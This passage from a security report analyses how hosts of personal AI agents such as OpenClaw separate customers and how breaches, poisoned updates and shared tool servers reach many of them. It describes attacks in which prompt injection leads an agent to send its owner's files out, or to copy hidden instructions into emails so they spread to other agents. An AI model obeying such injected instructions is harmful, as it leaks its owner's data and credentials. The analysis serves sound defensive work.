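The operator could narrow the session settings and give each user a named role, but OpenClaw describes these roles as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation", where a tenant is a customer. Approval prompts would not help the translator either, because a dishonest dentist would approve his own agent's snooping. Even honest users are not very careful with such prompts. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of them.

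Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested what happens when several people use one agent. They installed OpenClaw and three similar programs on virtual machines, restored each machine to a clean state before every attack, and monitored the operating system directly instead of relying on the agent's replies. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. When one user tried to extract another user's data, the attack succeeded on all four programs, including IronClaw, a rewrite designed for security. OpenClaw failed all 16 tests.

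OpenClaw's failure to separate its users is unsurprising given its documentation. The result for Nvidia's NemoClaw, which runs a whole OpenClaw instance inside a locked-down container, is more informative. The container stopped attempts to steal stored credentials, overwrite the agent's code and change its configuration. It did not stop one user from reading another's data, because both users shared the container.

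The choice of model made some difference. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the tests on IronClaw with GPT-5.5, they could not steal another user's data within their budget. Most of the other attacks still worked, so a host would be unwise to rely on the model to refuse them.

"Isolation" can therefore mean protection against at least three failures, which sellers and buyers often confuse. A customer may gain access to another customer's agent, a customer may gain access to the host's machine that runs the agents, or the host itself, including a dishonest employee or an intruder with an employee's powers, may gain access to its customers' agents. NemoClaw protected the machine from its users fairly well but did badly at protecting users from each other. One failure can also lead to another, since a customer who takes over the machine can usually reach everyone else on it.

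### A complete copy for each customer

OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* calls each customer's separate copy of the program a cell. Each cell is a full Gateway in a container, and administrators create and manage cells with the project's Fleet tool. Programs in a container have their own view of files, running processes and the network, but all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system.

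One command creates a cell. The settings below are the defaults that OpenClaw lists for Fleet.

| Part of the cell | What Fleet sets up | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Process | a separate Gateway, capped at 2 GB of memory, two processors and 512 processes | one customer's runaway agent using up the machine |
| Stored state | separate folders for settings, conversations, files and credentials | one agent opening another customer's files |
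| Token | a random 32-character code that gives access to the Gateway | one customer giving orders to another's Gateway |
| Network | a private network for each cell | direct connections between cells |
| Port | an entrance that accepts connections only from the same machine | strangers on the internet finding the Gateway |

Each customer's chat accounts also connect directly to that customer's own cell, rather than through a shared program that could deliver a message to the wrong person.

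The loopback-only port in the last row of the table would be weak protection without containers. Trilogy AI's *[Deep Dive] From Multi-Tier to Multi-Tenant* quotes a user who ran several Gateways on loopback on one machine and noticed that they shared a network namespace. Any program on that machine could therefore try to connect to any of them. He could accept this because all the Gateways were his and he was only separating his work from his private life. Customers who are strangers to each other also need separate containers. Each container has its own loopback address, so an agent that looks there for a Gateway finds only its own.

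Fleet does not restrict outgoing connections by default. A prompt injection can therefore make an agent send its owner's files to any address on the internet, even if the agent can't access another customer's cell. Blocking all outgoing traffic would also cut the agent off from an outside model and from Telegram, so a careful host has to maintain a list of permitted destinations. For an agent that browses the web, that list would either be very long or block sites the owner wants the agent to use.

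When an operator removes a cell, Fleet keeps the customer's data unless the operator adds an option to purge it. A customer who cancels a subscription cannot tell whether the host used that option.

OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* labels Fleet experimental, meaning its commands and container settings can change between releases without warning. The label probably still applies, because the notes for version 2026.11.3, released on 10 November and copied in Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), include no change to Fleet. The notes also include fixes that stop helper programs from inheriting Gateway secrets they don't need, so the project was still repairing boundaries inside a single Gateway a year after its first release.

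Fleet also manages only one machine and has no customer portal or billing. A host with thousands of customers needs its own control plane, the systems that create, update, access and stop all of their agents. Some developers began building one early. In March, a community design record, *ADR-002* (2026), adopted one Gateway per customer and chose Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, to manage the Gateways.

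*OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) announced the OpenClaw Foundation's own control plane on 29 September, with support for multiple tenants and "hard security boundaries". The project began at OpenAI, and the foundation has since developed it with Red Hat and Nvidia. Lin recommended it only for internal pilots until version 1.0, planned for later in the year. It is also meant for organisations that run agents for their own staff on their own infrastructure, and those staff trust one another much more than a public host's customers do.

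### The isolation ladder

Fleet's container is the lowest of three levels in what OpenClaw calls its isolation ladder. Hosts are supposed to choose a level based on how hostile their customers might be.

The hardened container is the lowest rung. Linux divides an administrator's powers into about forty capabilities, such as changing network settings, and Fleet removes all of them from the cell. It also prevents programs in the cell from gaining new privileges while they run. These measures stop an agent from opening a neighbour's files or making itself administrator by the usual routes. They cannot reliably stop an attack on the kernel, which all cells share and use to open files and make connections. A serious flaw in the kernel could let an attacker out of the container and onto the machine. Hardened containers are cheap to run, though each customer still needs a complete copy of the runtime.

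The middle level of isolation adds a layer between the agent and that shared kernel. gVisor is a substitute kernel that handles most of a program's requests itself, so the agent's code rarely touches the real one. Kata Containers gives each container a small virtual machine, or microVM, with its own kernel. An attacker who breaks that kernel is still inside the microVM and needs another flaw to get out. gVisor tends to slow down programs that open many files, while microVMs use extra memory and need processor features that many cheap rented servers lack.

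An operator could easily believe they were using gVisor or Kata when they were not, because Fleet's "runtime" option only chooses between Docker and Podman, two programs that manage containers. The operator has to configure gVisor or Kata separately.

The strongest form of separation gives each customer their own physical or virtual machine, administered separately. OpenClaw recommends this for customers who are hostile to each other or do not trust the same operator. An attacker who takes over the whole machine finds only one customer on it. Separate physical machines also prevent attacks through shared processor hardware, which separate virtual machines may not prevent.

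Giving each instance its own machine is the most expensive way to separate customers. The operator who fitted 500 OpenClaw instances onto 18 servers would need 500 machines, though most of them could be virtual.

The middle level of isolation looks like the sensible minimum for an independent host whose customers are strangers. Anybody with a bank card can sign up and run any code they like next to other people's mailbox tokens, and the kernel is too large a program to be the only barrier between customers. A family or small company that runs its own cells can reasonably stay at the lowest level.

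### The operator above the ladder

These isolation methods protect customers from each other and the machine from its customers, but they do much less to protect customers from the host. OpenClaw states that every tenant trusts the operator and the machine, and adds, "Resistance to a compromised host is a non-goal."

A host's administrator can read a cell's files, enter its container and replace the program it runs. Fleet keeps saved logins and the keys that encrypt them in separate folders, so someone who steals a backup of only one folder can't read the logins. But both folders are on the same machine, and the administrator can open both. Although Fleet displays each Gateway token only once, the administrator can look it up at any time by inspecting the container.

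OpenClaw is right to state this limit, because ordinary software has no defense against whoever controls the machine it runs on. Confidential computing, which requires special hardware, is a partial exception. Customers can easily miss the limit, because to most people an "isolated" agent sounds like one that nobody else can get into, while hosts usually mean only that other customers can't.

The limit matters even if every employee is honest, because an intruder who steals the host's control-plane credentials gains the same powers.

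A commercial host normally administers all its machines itself, so a customer who pays for a whole server is exposed to the company's staff in the same way as a customer in a shared container. A separate machine removes this exposure only if someone outside the company has sole administrative access to it, and a customer who has that access herself is self-hosting.

### The Claw Chain flaws

In May 2026, the security company Cyera published four flaws that are a good test of these arrangements. *Claw Chain* (2026) explains how an attacker could combine them to turn limited access into control of an OpenClaw agent. The attacker first has to get code running inside OpenShell, one of the sandboxes OpenClaw can use, for example through a malicious plugin or a prompt injection.

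Two of the flaws were race conditions, in which a program checks that a file is safe and an attacker swaps the file before the program uses it. One let the attacker read files outside the sandbox, and the other let them write there. A third flaw exposed environment variables through commands that had passed OpenClaw's safety check. The fourth let a program claim to be acting for the agent's owner, because OpenClaw did not check the claim against the login session behind it. Using all four, an attacker could steal credentials, take control of the agent's settings and schedule, and leave a backdoor.

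Cyera rated the write flaw critical, at 9.6 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) lists a second score of 6.3 for both race conditions, so the severity is debatable. OpenClaw's maintainers released fixes on 23 April, before Cyera published. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Could Enable Full AI Agent Takeover*, Cyera did not report any real attacks using the flaws.

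It is also unclear how many people were at risk. Cyera, which sells data-security products, cites two search engines' counts of OpenClaw servers reachable from the internet, one of about 65,000 and the other of about 180,000. Both counts include servers whether or not their owners had installed the fixes.

Cyera examined OpenClaw and did not test any host's setup, but its descriptions allow a reasonable guess at how far an attacker would have got in each setup.

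If strangers had shared the Gateway, the attacker's control of its settings would have brought control of every agent on it, and the attacker could have reached all the customers' credentials.

In a cell, an attacker who escaped from the sandbox would have landed inside that customer's container. None of the four flaws was in the Linux kernel or Docker, so none opened a way out of the container. The translator would have lost her tokens, her files and control of her agent, but other customers would probably have been safe. This assumes that the sandbox ran inside the cell or on its own machine. If a host had run many customers' sandboxes on one shared server to save money, an attacker who broke out of one might have reached the others.

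Giving each customer a separate Gateway, which is also the cheapest step, provides nearly all the protection against Claw Chain. MicroVMs and separate machines would have added little unless the attacker could also break the kernel. In that case the hardened container would fail, and only microVMs and separate machines would still keep customers apart.

No level of isolation would have protected the customer whose agent the attacker broke into, because her credentials were in the same isolated environment as the agent. Keeping them in a credential broker outside that environment would have protected her better.

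Installing the fix might not have been enough for her either. When Fleet upgrades a cell, it replaces the container but keeps the stored state so the agent doesn't lose its memory. A backdoor planted in the agent's settings could therefore survive the upgrade. Cyera's advice to replace every credential the agent could reach is sound, but a host would also have to inspect the stored state of each affected cell.

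The two race conditions added less risk for many users than their scores suggest, because both let an attacker escape a sandbox that OpenClaw leaves off by default. Without the sandbox, an attacker who can get the agent to run a command already has the access that an escape would give.

### What hosts advertise and what researchers have tested

Few hosts make clear in their public descriptions which level of isolation a customer is paying for. MyClaw advertises a private container, which suggests the lowest level but could also mean a container inside a microVM. OpenAI says each Dot has its own cloud computer, and Meta describes a dedicated secure computer for each Muse agent. Either could be anything from a container to a separate machine.

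Donely, another independent host, offers containers and dedicated computing, and adds access controls and audit logs on higher tiers such as its $50-a-month Team plan. These details come from ClawBeat's *Donely vs Self-Hosting OpenClaw* (2026), a machine-written summary of a blog post, which also notes that Donely's documents give inconsistent reliability figures. Dedicated computing mainly prevents a busy neighbour from slowing an agent down, and may or may not include a separate kernel. Audit logs record who did what, which helps after one customer has reached another's agent but does not prevent it.

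No published independent test seems to have checked any of these claims. Pirch and colleagues come closest, but they tested agent software with several users on one instance, the arrangement that per-customer containers are meant to avoid. Their results are a strong reason not to buy from a host that puts strangers on a shared Gateway, but they don't show whether MyClaw's containers keep customers apart or how OpenAI separates one Dot from another.

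Such a test would not be hard to design. With the host's permission, a researcher could open two accounts, put a marked file and a harmless token in one, and try to reach them from the other. The researcher could then try to reach the underlying machine, preferably on a copy of the system with no real customer data. No attack from a customer's account can reveal the host's own access, so an auditor would have to work from inside the company and count the employees and programs that can enter a running cell.

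## How one break-in at a host reaches many customers

Separate containers isolate one customer's agent from another's, but an attacker who has the host's own keys can open every container without moving from agent to agent. A compromise's blast radius is the set of customers and accounts it can reach.

Suppose a host has 10,000 customers in separate containers, and each has connected eight credentials: tokens for a mailbox, a calendar and a file store, a model API key, two bot tokens, a shop's session cookie and a bank card. An attacker who takes over one agent, perhaps by prompt injection, gets that customer's eight credentials. If the attacker instead steals a key to the control plane, from which the host runs every agent, they can get up to 80,000.

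That second figure is a maximum, since the host may catch the intruder partway through. Attackers can also reach many customers without a control-plane key by poisoning an update, breaking into a shared store of secrets, exploiting an add-on that many customers use, or getting one person's agent to infect another's. Isolating customers from one another helps against only some of these routes.

### The control plane as a target

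Like the agents, the host's own programs need credentials they can use unattended, such as a key for installing a new version on 10,000 agents overnight. Isolation between customers can help keep an attacker who starts out as an ordinary customer from reaching such a key, but it doesn't help once the key has been stolen.

The clearest published example is Smithery, a registry of tool servers. Tool servers are programs that give an agent access to resources such as a search engine or a database, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers could run their servers themselves or have Smithery host them. To have a server hosted, a developer put its code on GitHub with a settings file and build instructions. Smithery's build machine then copied the code and followed the instructions to produce an image, which is a packaged program ready to run in a container.

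In June 2025 the security company GitGuardian noticed that one line of the settings file set which folder the build could use, and that Smithery accepted any folder on the build machine. The researchers could not choose the whole disk, because the build account had to be able to read everything in the chosen folder and they had to know where in it their build instructions would be. The folder one level above their code met both conditions and turned out to be the build account's home directory.

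Their first build sent a list of the files there to a server they controlled. One was a Docker configuration file, which often contains logins. A second build sent that file's contents, including a token for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines ran Smithery's servers.

The build machine apparently needed this token only for Fly.io's image store. But Fly.io used the same type of token for controlling machines, distinguishing the two uses only by the token's permissions, and Smithery's token had permission for both. The researchers used it to list 3,243 applications, most of them hosted tool servers and some of them parts of Smithery's own service. They ran a harmless command on one server and found that they had full administrative control. They then recorded that server's incoming traffic and saw a request containing the sender's API key for the Brave search engine.

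They reported all this to Smithery on 13 June, three days after finding the flaw. Smithery replied the same day, replaced the token and partly fixed the flaw on 14 June, and finished the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anybody had exploited the flaw, and French (2025), in *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers*, reported the same. GitGuardian doesn't describe the logs behind that finding, so the finding is reassuring but not conclusive.

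Smithery hosted tool servers rather than agents, so a thief might have to wait for clients to send their keys. An agent's container usually already stores its owner's tokens, conversations and memory, so the same level of control would give a thief all eight credentials at once.

Any agent host that builds customers' own skills or plugins on its machines would have the same route from a customer's build to a host-wide key. A host that gives every customer the same tested copy of OpenClaw avoids that route, though it still needs a powerful key somewhere. Isolation would also have the same limits at an agent host. Fly.io separates its containers with hardware virtualization, roughly the middle level of OpenClaw's isolation ladder, but this made no difference because the token gave the researchers authorized access to every machine.

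### When the attackers were real

Railway, a company that runs applications for software developers, suffered a similar attack in October 2026. The attack began on a build machine that several customers shared (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). At 07:28 UTC on 20 October, the attacker used a previously unknown flaw to partly escape an isolated build and read files on the underlying machine. One file contained a credential that build servers used to log in to Railway's internal systems.

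Railway intended this credential only for finishing builds, but the internal system that schedules build tasks also accepted it. The attacker used it to read records of other builds, including some of the secrets customers had supplied. Railway builds some of its own services on the same platform, so the attacker was also able to use the records to get a copy of the company's source code. An alert about odd requests reached an engineer at 13:58, six and a half hours after the break-in. Railway replaced the credential at 17:28 and let customers build again, unaware that the attacker had the code and could search it for another way in.

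The attacker found one, and Railway did not shut them out for good until 09:24 the next morning. By then the attacker had decrypted stored variables belonging to at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Those figures imply a total of more than five million workspaces, so even a small share meant a very large number of victims. Better isolation between builds would have stopped the first step. After that, the damage depended on how many internal systems accepted a single credential.

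A company can also create such a path through a tool it doesn't consider part of production. Defang, which deploys developers' applications to the cloud, used a separate GitHub app for testing (Defang, 2026). The app was installed on only two of Defang's code repositories, but it had more permissions than it needed. On 12 November an attacker acting as that app added code to one repository and labelled it a release. Defang's production system accepted any code labelled as a release, so it ran the attacker's code with access to production credentials. The attacker copied those credentials and used them to download the main database.

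Defang confirmed the theft on 23 November, eleven days later. Some of the stolen credentials could also have given access to the repositories and cloud accounts of customers who had installed Defang's GitHub App. Defang has replaced the credentials, but it told these customers to run further checks that only they could run.

Even complete separation between customers cannot stop an intruder whom the customers' own systems recognize as their supplier. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an attacker who had credentials from an Amazon cloud account associated with Qubole, a data-processing company. Qubole's customers had entirely separate Amazon accounts, but had set up roles in them that trusted Qubole's account. Between 14 and 26 October the attacker used those roles to enter several customers' accounts, collect secrets, read stored data and test further credentials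 found there. A personal agent's connection to a mailbox relies on much the same trust, since Google accepts requests from whoever has the host's token.

### A poisoned update

Customers pay a host partly to install updates for them. If an attacker gets a malicious update into the host's release system, the host will deliver it to all 10,000 containers. With the containers isolated, each malicious copy can steal only from its own container, but this doesn't reduce the total stolen because every container has a copy.

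The malicious code can also come from a supplier, such as LiteLLM, a program that lets software use many companies' models through one interface. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the theft of three GitHub tokens to a master key that somebody put in a public code repository in May. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system published a compromised version, 1.107.0, to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and to the project's stores of container images. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), nobody had revoked the leaked key, and the malicious version stole credentials and installed a backdoor.

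A host that placed LiteLLM between its agents and their models, and updated it automatically, could have installed that backdoor within hours. If its customers all shared one LiteLLM service, that service would also have held every customer's model key.

Hosts can reduce this risk by releasing updates in stages. If the hypothetical host gave each new version to 1% of customers for a day, a malicious version would reach only 100 agents and 800 credentials that day. This only works if somebody notices the problem before the day ends. Staging also delays security fixes for the other 99% of customers, so the host would want a faster procedure for urgent patches, which an attacker would want to use to avoid the staged release.

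### A shared store of secrets

Some hosting companies store all customers' secrets in one central system and supply them to each container when it starts. An intruder who can read and decrypt that store gets every customer's secrets without entering any container, so isolating the agents from each other doesn't prevent the theft. A credential broker carries the same risk because it keeps tokens in one place. Encrypting each customer's secrets with a different key helps only if no single program can use all the keys.

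Northflank, which runs developers' applications and databases, had to treat all the secrets its customers stored with it as exposed. Its *Status Page* (2026) records that the security company Wiz sent it an alert at 11:43 UTC on 30 October. Northflank made its first repair nineteen minutes later and published a warning at 13:40. Soon afterwards it told customers, "Assume all environment variables have been decrypted. Disable/rotate all keys." The warning covered secrets attached to individual programs, shared by a group of programs, or applied to everything. By 15:12, several customers had confirmed that somebody had used their AI keys.

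Northflank's instruction was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that the attackers took every variable. KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) reported the next day that the company had not disclosed how the attackers got in, how many customers they affected or which AI providers' keys they used. The break-in is therefore confirmed to have affected "several customers", but it could have affected all of them. Northflank first repaired its network policies, the rules about which programs may connect to which. Some internal separation may have failed, but that is a guess.

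Trigger.dev runs developers' tasks on schedules and in response to events, which makes it one of the closer parallels to a company that hosts always-on agents. *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026), published on 1 November, reports that an attacker gained access to the environment variables of "a subset of organizations". Trigger.dev blocked the exploit and emailed the owners of the affected accounts. The announcement doesn't give the cause or the number of organizations affected, which could be anywhere from a few to nearly all of Trigger.dev's customers.

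These two breaches were part of a wave. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October, including Railway, Northflank and OpenCode, and three more in the first days of November. They found no single flaw behind the attacks, but the attacks had a common target, stored environment variables, especially keys that give access to AI models. Railway believes its attacker wanted to sell such keys to people who train models on the outputs of better models.

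One of the nine, Zeabur, is closing down because of a breach that exposed 321,810 accounts, according to *Zeabur Breach Exposes 321,810 Accounts* (Lojo, 2026). The Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網 reported in *Zeabur資安風暴延燒！暗網驚見612GB「完整資料」打包開賣* that a criminal seller had offered 612 GB described as Zeabur's complete data, including the keys that manage its cloud systems. Zeabur's founder replied that early findings pointed mainly to stolen environment variables and gave no evidence of a wholesale leak of customer data. If the seller did have the management keys, the damage would go beyond the stolen variables.

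The victims of such a breach may never have heard of the company that lost their data. Fireworks AI, another of the nine, runs models for other businesses, including the note-taking service Notion. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the attackers obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and that most of the transcripts could not be linked to anyone. Data from hosted agents can leak the same way. The translator's mail goes to a model provider with every request, so it could leak from that provider even if her host made no mistakes.

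These companies host tool servers, websites and developers' applications rather than personal agents, so any conclusion about MyClaw or Meta is an inference from their experience. The inference is fairly direct for an independent host, because it also stores the model keys that these attackers were looking for. An attacker who came for those keys would find mailbox tokens alongside them. This wave of attacks gives less direct evidence about developer hosts, because they don't need their customers to supply a model key.

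### A connector or add-on that many people use

Mittwald, a German web host popular with design agencies, offered its customers a shared MCP tool server. It let them connect an AI assistant to mStudio, the control panel for their websites, databases and mailboxes.

KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) gives the company's timeline of the attack. The attacker first tested a flaw in the MCP server on 21 October. From 23 October they behaved like an ordinary customer, opening test accounts and trying simple attacks. On 27 October they registered another account and exploited the flaw within minutes. On 4 November, eight days after the successful attack and two weeks after the first test, Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour, blocked the first account and shut down the server.

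The attacker read session tokens, not passwords. Each token gave access to every project its owner could reach, and Mittwald found 56 compromised projects. An agency may run many clients' websites from one login, so the attacker could have read the tokens of far fewer than 56 people. Mittwald cancelled all the tokens and blocked customers' API keys as a precaution. It has found no sign that anyone published customer data, and it is telling affected customers individually whether the attacker retrieved their files, databases or mail.

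Isolating the websites from each other could not have prevented this, because the MCP server was in front of all of them and acted with each customer's permissions. Tokens that were read-only or limited to one project would have reduced the damage.

Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, promised to publish a detailed account in the week of 9 November. By 13 November it had not appeared, and Mittwald had not explained the flaw. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reported that the flaw could be in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP software it used. Knowing which would help other hosts, since they may use the same software. On the night before 12 November, attackers exploited a flaw in Mittwald's public website. Mittwald shut down mStudio again as a precaution but found no sign that the attackers had reached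 internal systems.

Meyer believes the attacker used AI, because some steps came only seconds apart. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) notes that the company has offered no proof beyond this timing, and that an ordinary script can also work that fast.

A host could also run a separate tool server for each customer, which would protect against some flaws in the shared software. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) describes five flaws that the maintainers of the official MCP toolkit for the TypeScript programming language announced on 20 October. One of them can cause a server to send one client's answers to another. Installing the new version doesn't fix that flaw or two of the others unless developers also change their own code or settings. If the translator and the dentist used the same faulty server, she could receive his search results even if their agents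 ran in fully separate containers. Separate servers would prevent this because each would have only one client.

Customers can also install malicious add-ons themselves. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a developer uploaded a package called postmark-mcp on 15 September 2025 and two days later released a version that stole users' emails. The package imitated a genuine tool for sending email through the company Postmark. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* estimated that it had 1,500 downloads a week and had reached hundreds of developers' workflows.

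Running each customer's agent in a separate container limits the harm a malicious add-on can do. If 200 of the hypothetical host's 10,000 customers installed one, it could read their mail, but the other customers would be safe as long as the containers kept the agents isolated. The host can undo much of that protection by recommending the add-on in its own catalogue or installing it on every agent by default, since the add-on then spreads as widely as a malicious update.

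### Agents that write to other people's agents

An infected agent can attack another by email, without breaking into any system. Suppose an attacker takes over the translator's agent with a hidden instruction, which also tells the agent to copy the instruction into every email it sends. The dentist's agent reads one of those emails, follows the instruction and starts doing the same. Isolating the two containers from each other does not prevent this, because both owners want their agents to read email. The attack also works between agents at different hosts.

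Such an infection can keep growing only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. That average is *k* × *p*, where *k* is the number of other agents that read an infected agent's messages and *p* is the chance that each of them obeys. With invented figures of *k* = 5 and *p* = 0.1, the average is 0.5, and the infection dies out after reaching about two agents in total, including the first. If *p* rises to 0.3, the average is 1.5, and the infection can keep spreading until it runs out of new agents or somebody stops it.

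A host can affect both numbers. If all its customers use the same model and standing instructions, a message that fools one agent is more likely to fool the rest. Requiring approval before agents write to strangers reduces *k*. A popular meeting place for agents raises *k* because many of them can read a single post. Moltbook, for example, was a social network where agents posted messages for each other. People sometimes call it a host, but it didn't run those agents.

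An attacker can also skip the chain and email all 10,000 customers directly. If 1% of the agents obeyed the emailed instructions, the attacker would control 100 agents and their 800 credentials without touching the control plane. GitGuardian points out that a hijacked tool server can also put malicious instructions into the answers it returns to its clients' models. An attacker with Smithery's token could have tried this through some 3,000 servers at once.

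### Making 80,000 smaller

The invented host could start by limiting what each of its keys can do. A key that can only restart agents exposes no credentials, though a thief could still use it to interrupt every customer's service. Support staff could have a key that opens only the agents they are currently repairing. The key that installs updates is harder to make safe, because whoever has it can install a program that reads everything. Even without its extra permissions, Smithery's token might have been dangerous for this reason if it let a thief replace the images in the store.

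The host could also divide its customers into five regions of 2,000, each with its own control plane and keys. It could keep the long-lived tokens for mail, calendars and files in a separate broker, so that the agents' containers hold only tokens that expire after an hour. The other five credentials, such as the bot tokens and the bank card, don't normally come in a one-hour version.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Agents one stolen key can enter | Credentials exposed | Still usable an hour after the host removes the intruder |
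|---|---|---|---|
| One key for all agents | 10,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Five regions with separate keys | 2,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Five regions, plus one-hour tokens for mail, calendar and files | 2,000 | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| The same, with a key that opens only 100 agents under repair | 100 | 800 | 500 |

The last column assumes that nobody cancels anything during that hour and that the intruder never reaches the broker. It also treats all credentials as equal, although a mailbox token is worth far more than most.

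Splitting customers into five regions with separate keys doesn't lower the expected loss if each key is as likely to be stolen as the single key was. If that chance is *p* per year, the expected loss is 5 × *p* × 16,000, the same 80,000 × *p* as before. The split makes losing everything at once much less likely and a smaller loss more likely. It is still worthwhile, because a host can help 2,000 people replace their credentials more easily than 10,000, and it may survive the breach. But the benefit disappears if one build server has all five keys or every region gets the same update at once.

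The October attacks also suggest how quickly a token needs to expire. Read and McCarthy followed two stolen AI keys. Thieves first tested them within 30 minutes of the reported theft, during a one-minute sweep through several organizations' keys. Heavy use of one key began four days later and came to about 800,000 requests in thirty hours. A one-hour token would have worked when the thieves first tested it but expired long before the heavy use began. A one-hour limit might not protect a mailbox, though, because a thief may need only half an hour of access.

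Attackers are also getting faster. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports very rapid growth in successful attacks carried out with AI agents. Short-lived tokens do little until the host has removed the intruder, and Railway took six and a half hours to notice one, while Mittwald took eight days. Separate regions and keys with narrow permissions limit the damage from the start, even if nobody has noticed the break-in.

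## Whether a hosted agent is safer than a self-run one

The October break-ins gave customers a reason to distrust hosts, but attackers can also get into self-run agents, whose owners may have no time to patch them and nobody to notice an intruder. No one has directly measured whether attackers take over more hosted or self-run agents, so the comparison has to rest on internet scans, a few well-documented flaws and some arithmetic.

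### What a host can do better

Patching is the strongest argument for hosting, because a host can test a release once and install it for everyone. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, more than six a day. Many were probably minor, but someone with an unrelated job will not read that many to find out. Reports have since slowed but not stopped. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of OpenClaw's own post, the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 more vulnerabilities, two of them high-severity, which the project has since fixed. Updating also takes some care. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) told users to back up their data before upgrading.

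A host can also get the network settings right for all its customers. By default, the Gateway accepts connections only from its own machine. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed scheme for classifying agents, reports that Gateways are often exposed to the public internet anyway, because of a mistake in Docker's settings, a cloud deployment or the owner's choice.

Users' complaints are consistent with this. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw and found 521 instances of known types of security weakness. Faulty access control made up 35.3% of them and exposure 18.4%, and a competent host could prevent many of both by choosing the right settings. Injection made up another 16.7%, which hosting does little to prevent because a hosted agent reads the same emails. People post about the faults they notice, so these percentages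 may not match what attackers exploit.

A host may also have staff on duty to respond to an intrusion at night, and hosting keeps the agent off the computer its owner uses for banking. The owner could also keep the agent off that computer by running it on a rented server that she administers herself.

Hosts make all these points in their advertising, such as MyClaw's list of what goes wrong when people run agents at home and Donely's comparison of itself with self-hosting. This marketing deserves no weight as evidence until hosts publish how many of their customers' agents have been taken over by attackers.

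### What the exposure counts counted

Most of the evidence against self-hosting comes from scans, in which a company tries to connect to addresses across the internet and checks the responses for signs of OpenClaw. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for the title of the program's control page. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* (2026) used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported a scan by the security company SecurityScorecard, and the security vendor Penligent collected later figures from SecurityScorecard's live dashboard. An article on longform.social gives a later Censys figure.

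| Date in 2026 | Count | What it counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | control pages with either of two earlier names in the title | Censys |
| early February | 24,478 | servers listed by Shodan | Cyera |
| February | 40,214 | instances, at 28,663 internet addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
| after that | over 135,000, then over 220,000 | instances on a live dashboard | Penligent |
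| late March | over 500,000 | instances "reported as internet-facing" | *ASTELD* |
| 31 March | 63,070 | services that matched Censys's fingerprint | longform.social |
| May | about 65,000 | servers listed by Shodan | Cyera |
| May | about 180,000 | servers listed by ZoomEye, a similar search engine | Cyera |

The figures for late March differ by a factor of eight, so growth cannot explain the whole spread. The figures also depend heavily on how agents are counted. Several agents can share an address, and an agent's address can change. According to longform.social, Shodan finds only machines whose response names the software, so it misses some.

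A published figure of 245,000 matches the sum of the two May counts. Adding them is a mistake because servers found by both search engines are counted twice. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* treats the two counts as the ends of a range, which is the better reading.

An exposed agent is one that a stranger can contact. The stranger may find a login page, but if the owner has set the agent up badly, they may get full access. Krebs on Security (2026) reports a warning from the penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly that outsiders can read a misconfigured agent's configuration file, including every credential in it. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks, describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control pages in January, read credentials for connected applications and gained full control of the container.

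It is unclear how many of the exposed agents were that easy to enter. SecurityScorecard called 63% of the deployments it saw vulnerable, but linked only 1,493 of them to known vulnerabilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that 12,812 were open to remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run commands on them from afar. These counts must be based on different definitions of "vulnerable".

There is even less evidence of actual compromise. SecurityScorecard "correlated" 549 of its 40,214 instances, or 1.4%, with earlier breach activity, but that activity may have come from a previous renter of the same address or from before the owner installed OpenClaw. Attackers have been looking for AI software. A decoy server described by the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded 52 requests for it, including for OpenClaw, between 10 March and 13 April, though these requests don't show that any real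 agent was compromised.

The scans are also weaker evidence about self-hosting than people usually assume. Cyera found that rented cloud servers made up the great majority of its February list, and that most of the instances were not online. A laptop behind a home router rarely shows up in such a scan. Some of the rented servers could belong to independent hosts, whose customers' agents look the same from outside as self-run ones. Commercial set-ups can loosen the defaults too. *OpenClaw gateway*, a quick-start guide from the cloud provider E2B, includes a step labelled "Set insecure control UI flags". The counts show that many people, and perhaps some companies, put Gateways on the internet carelessly, but they don't measure how often self-run agents are compromised.

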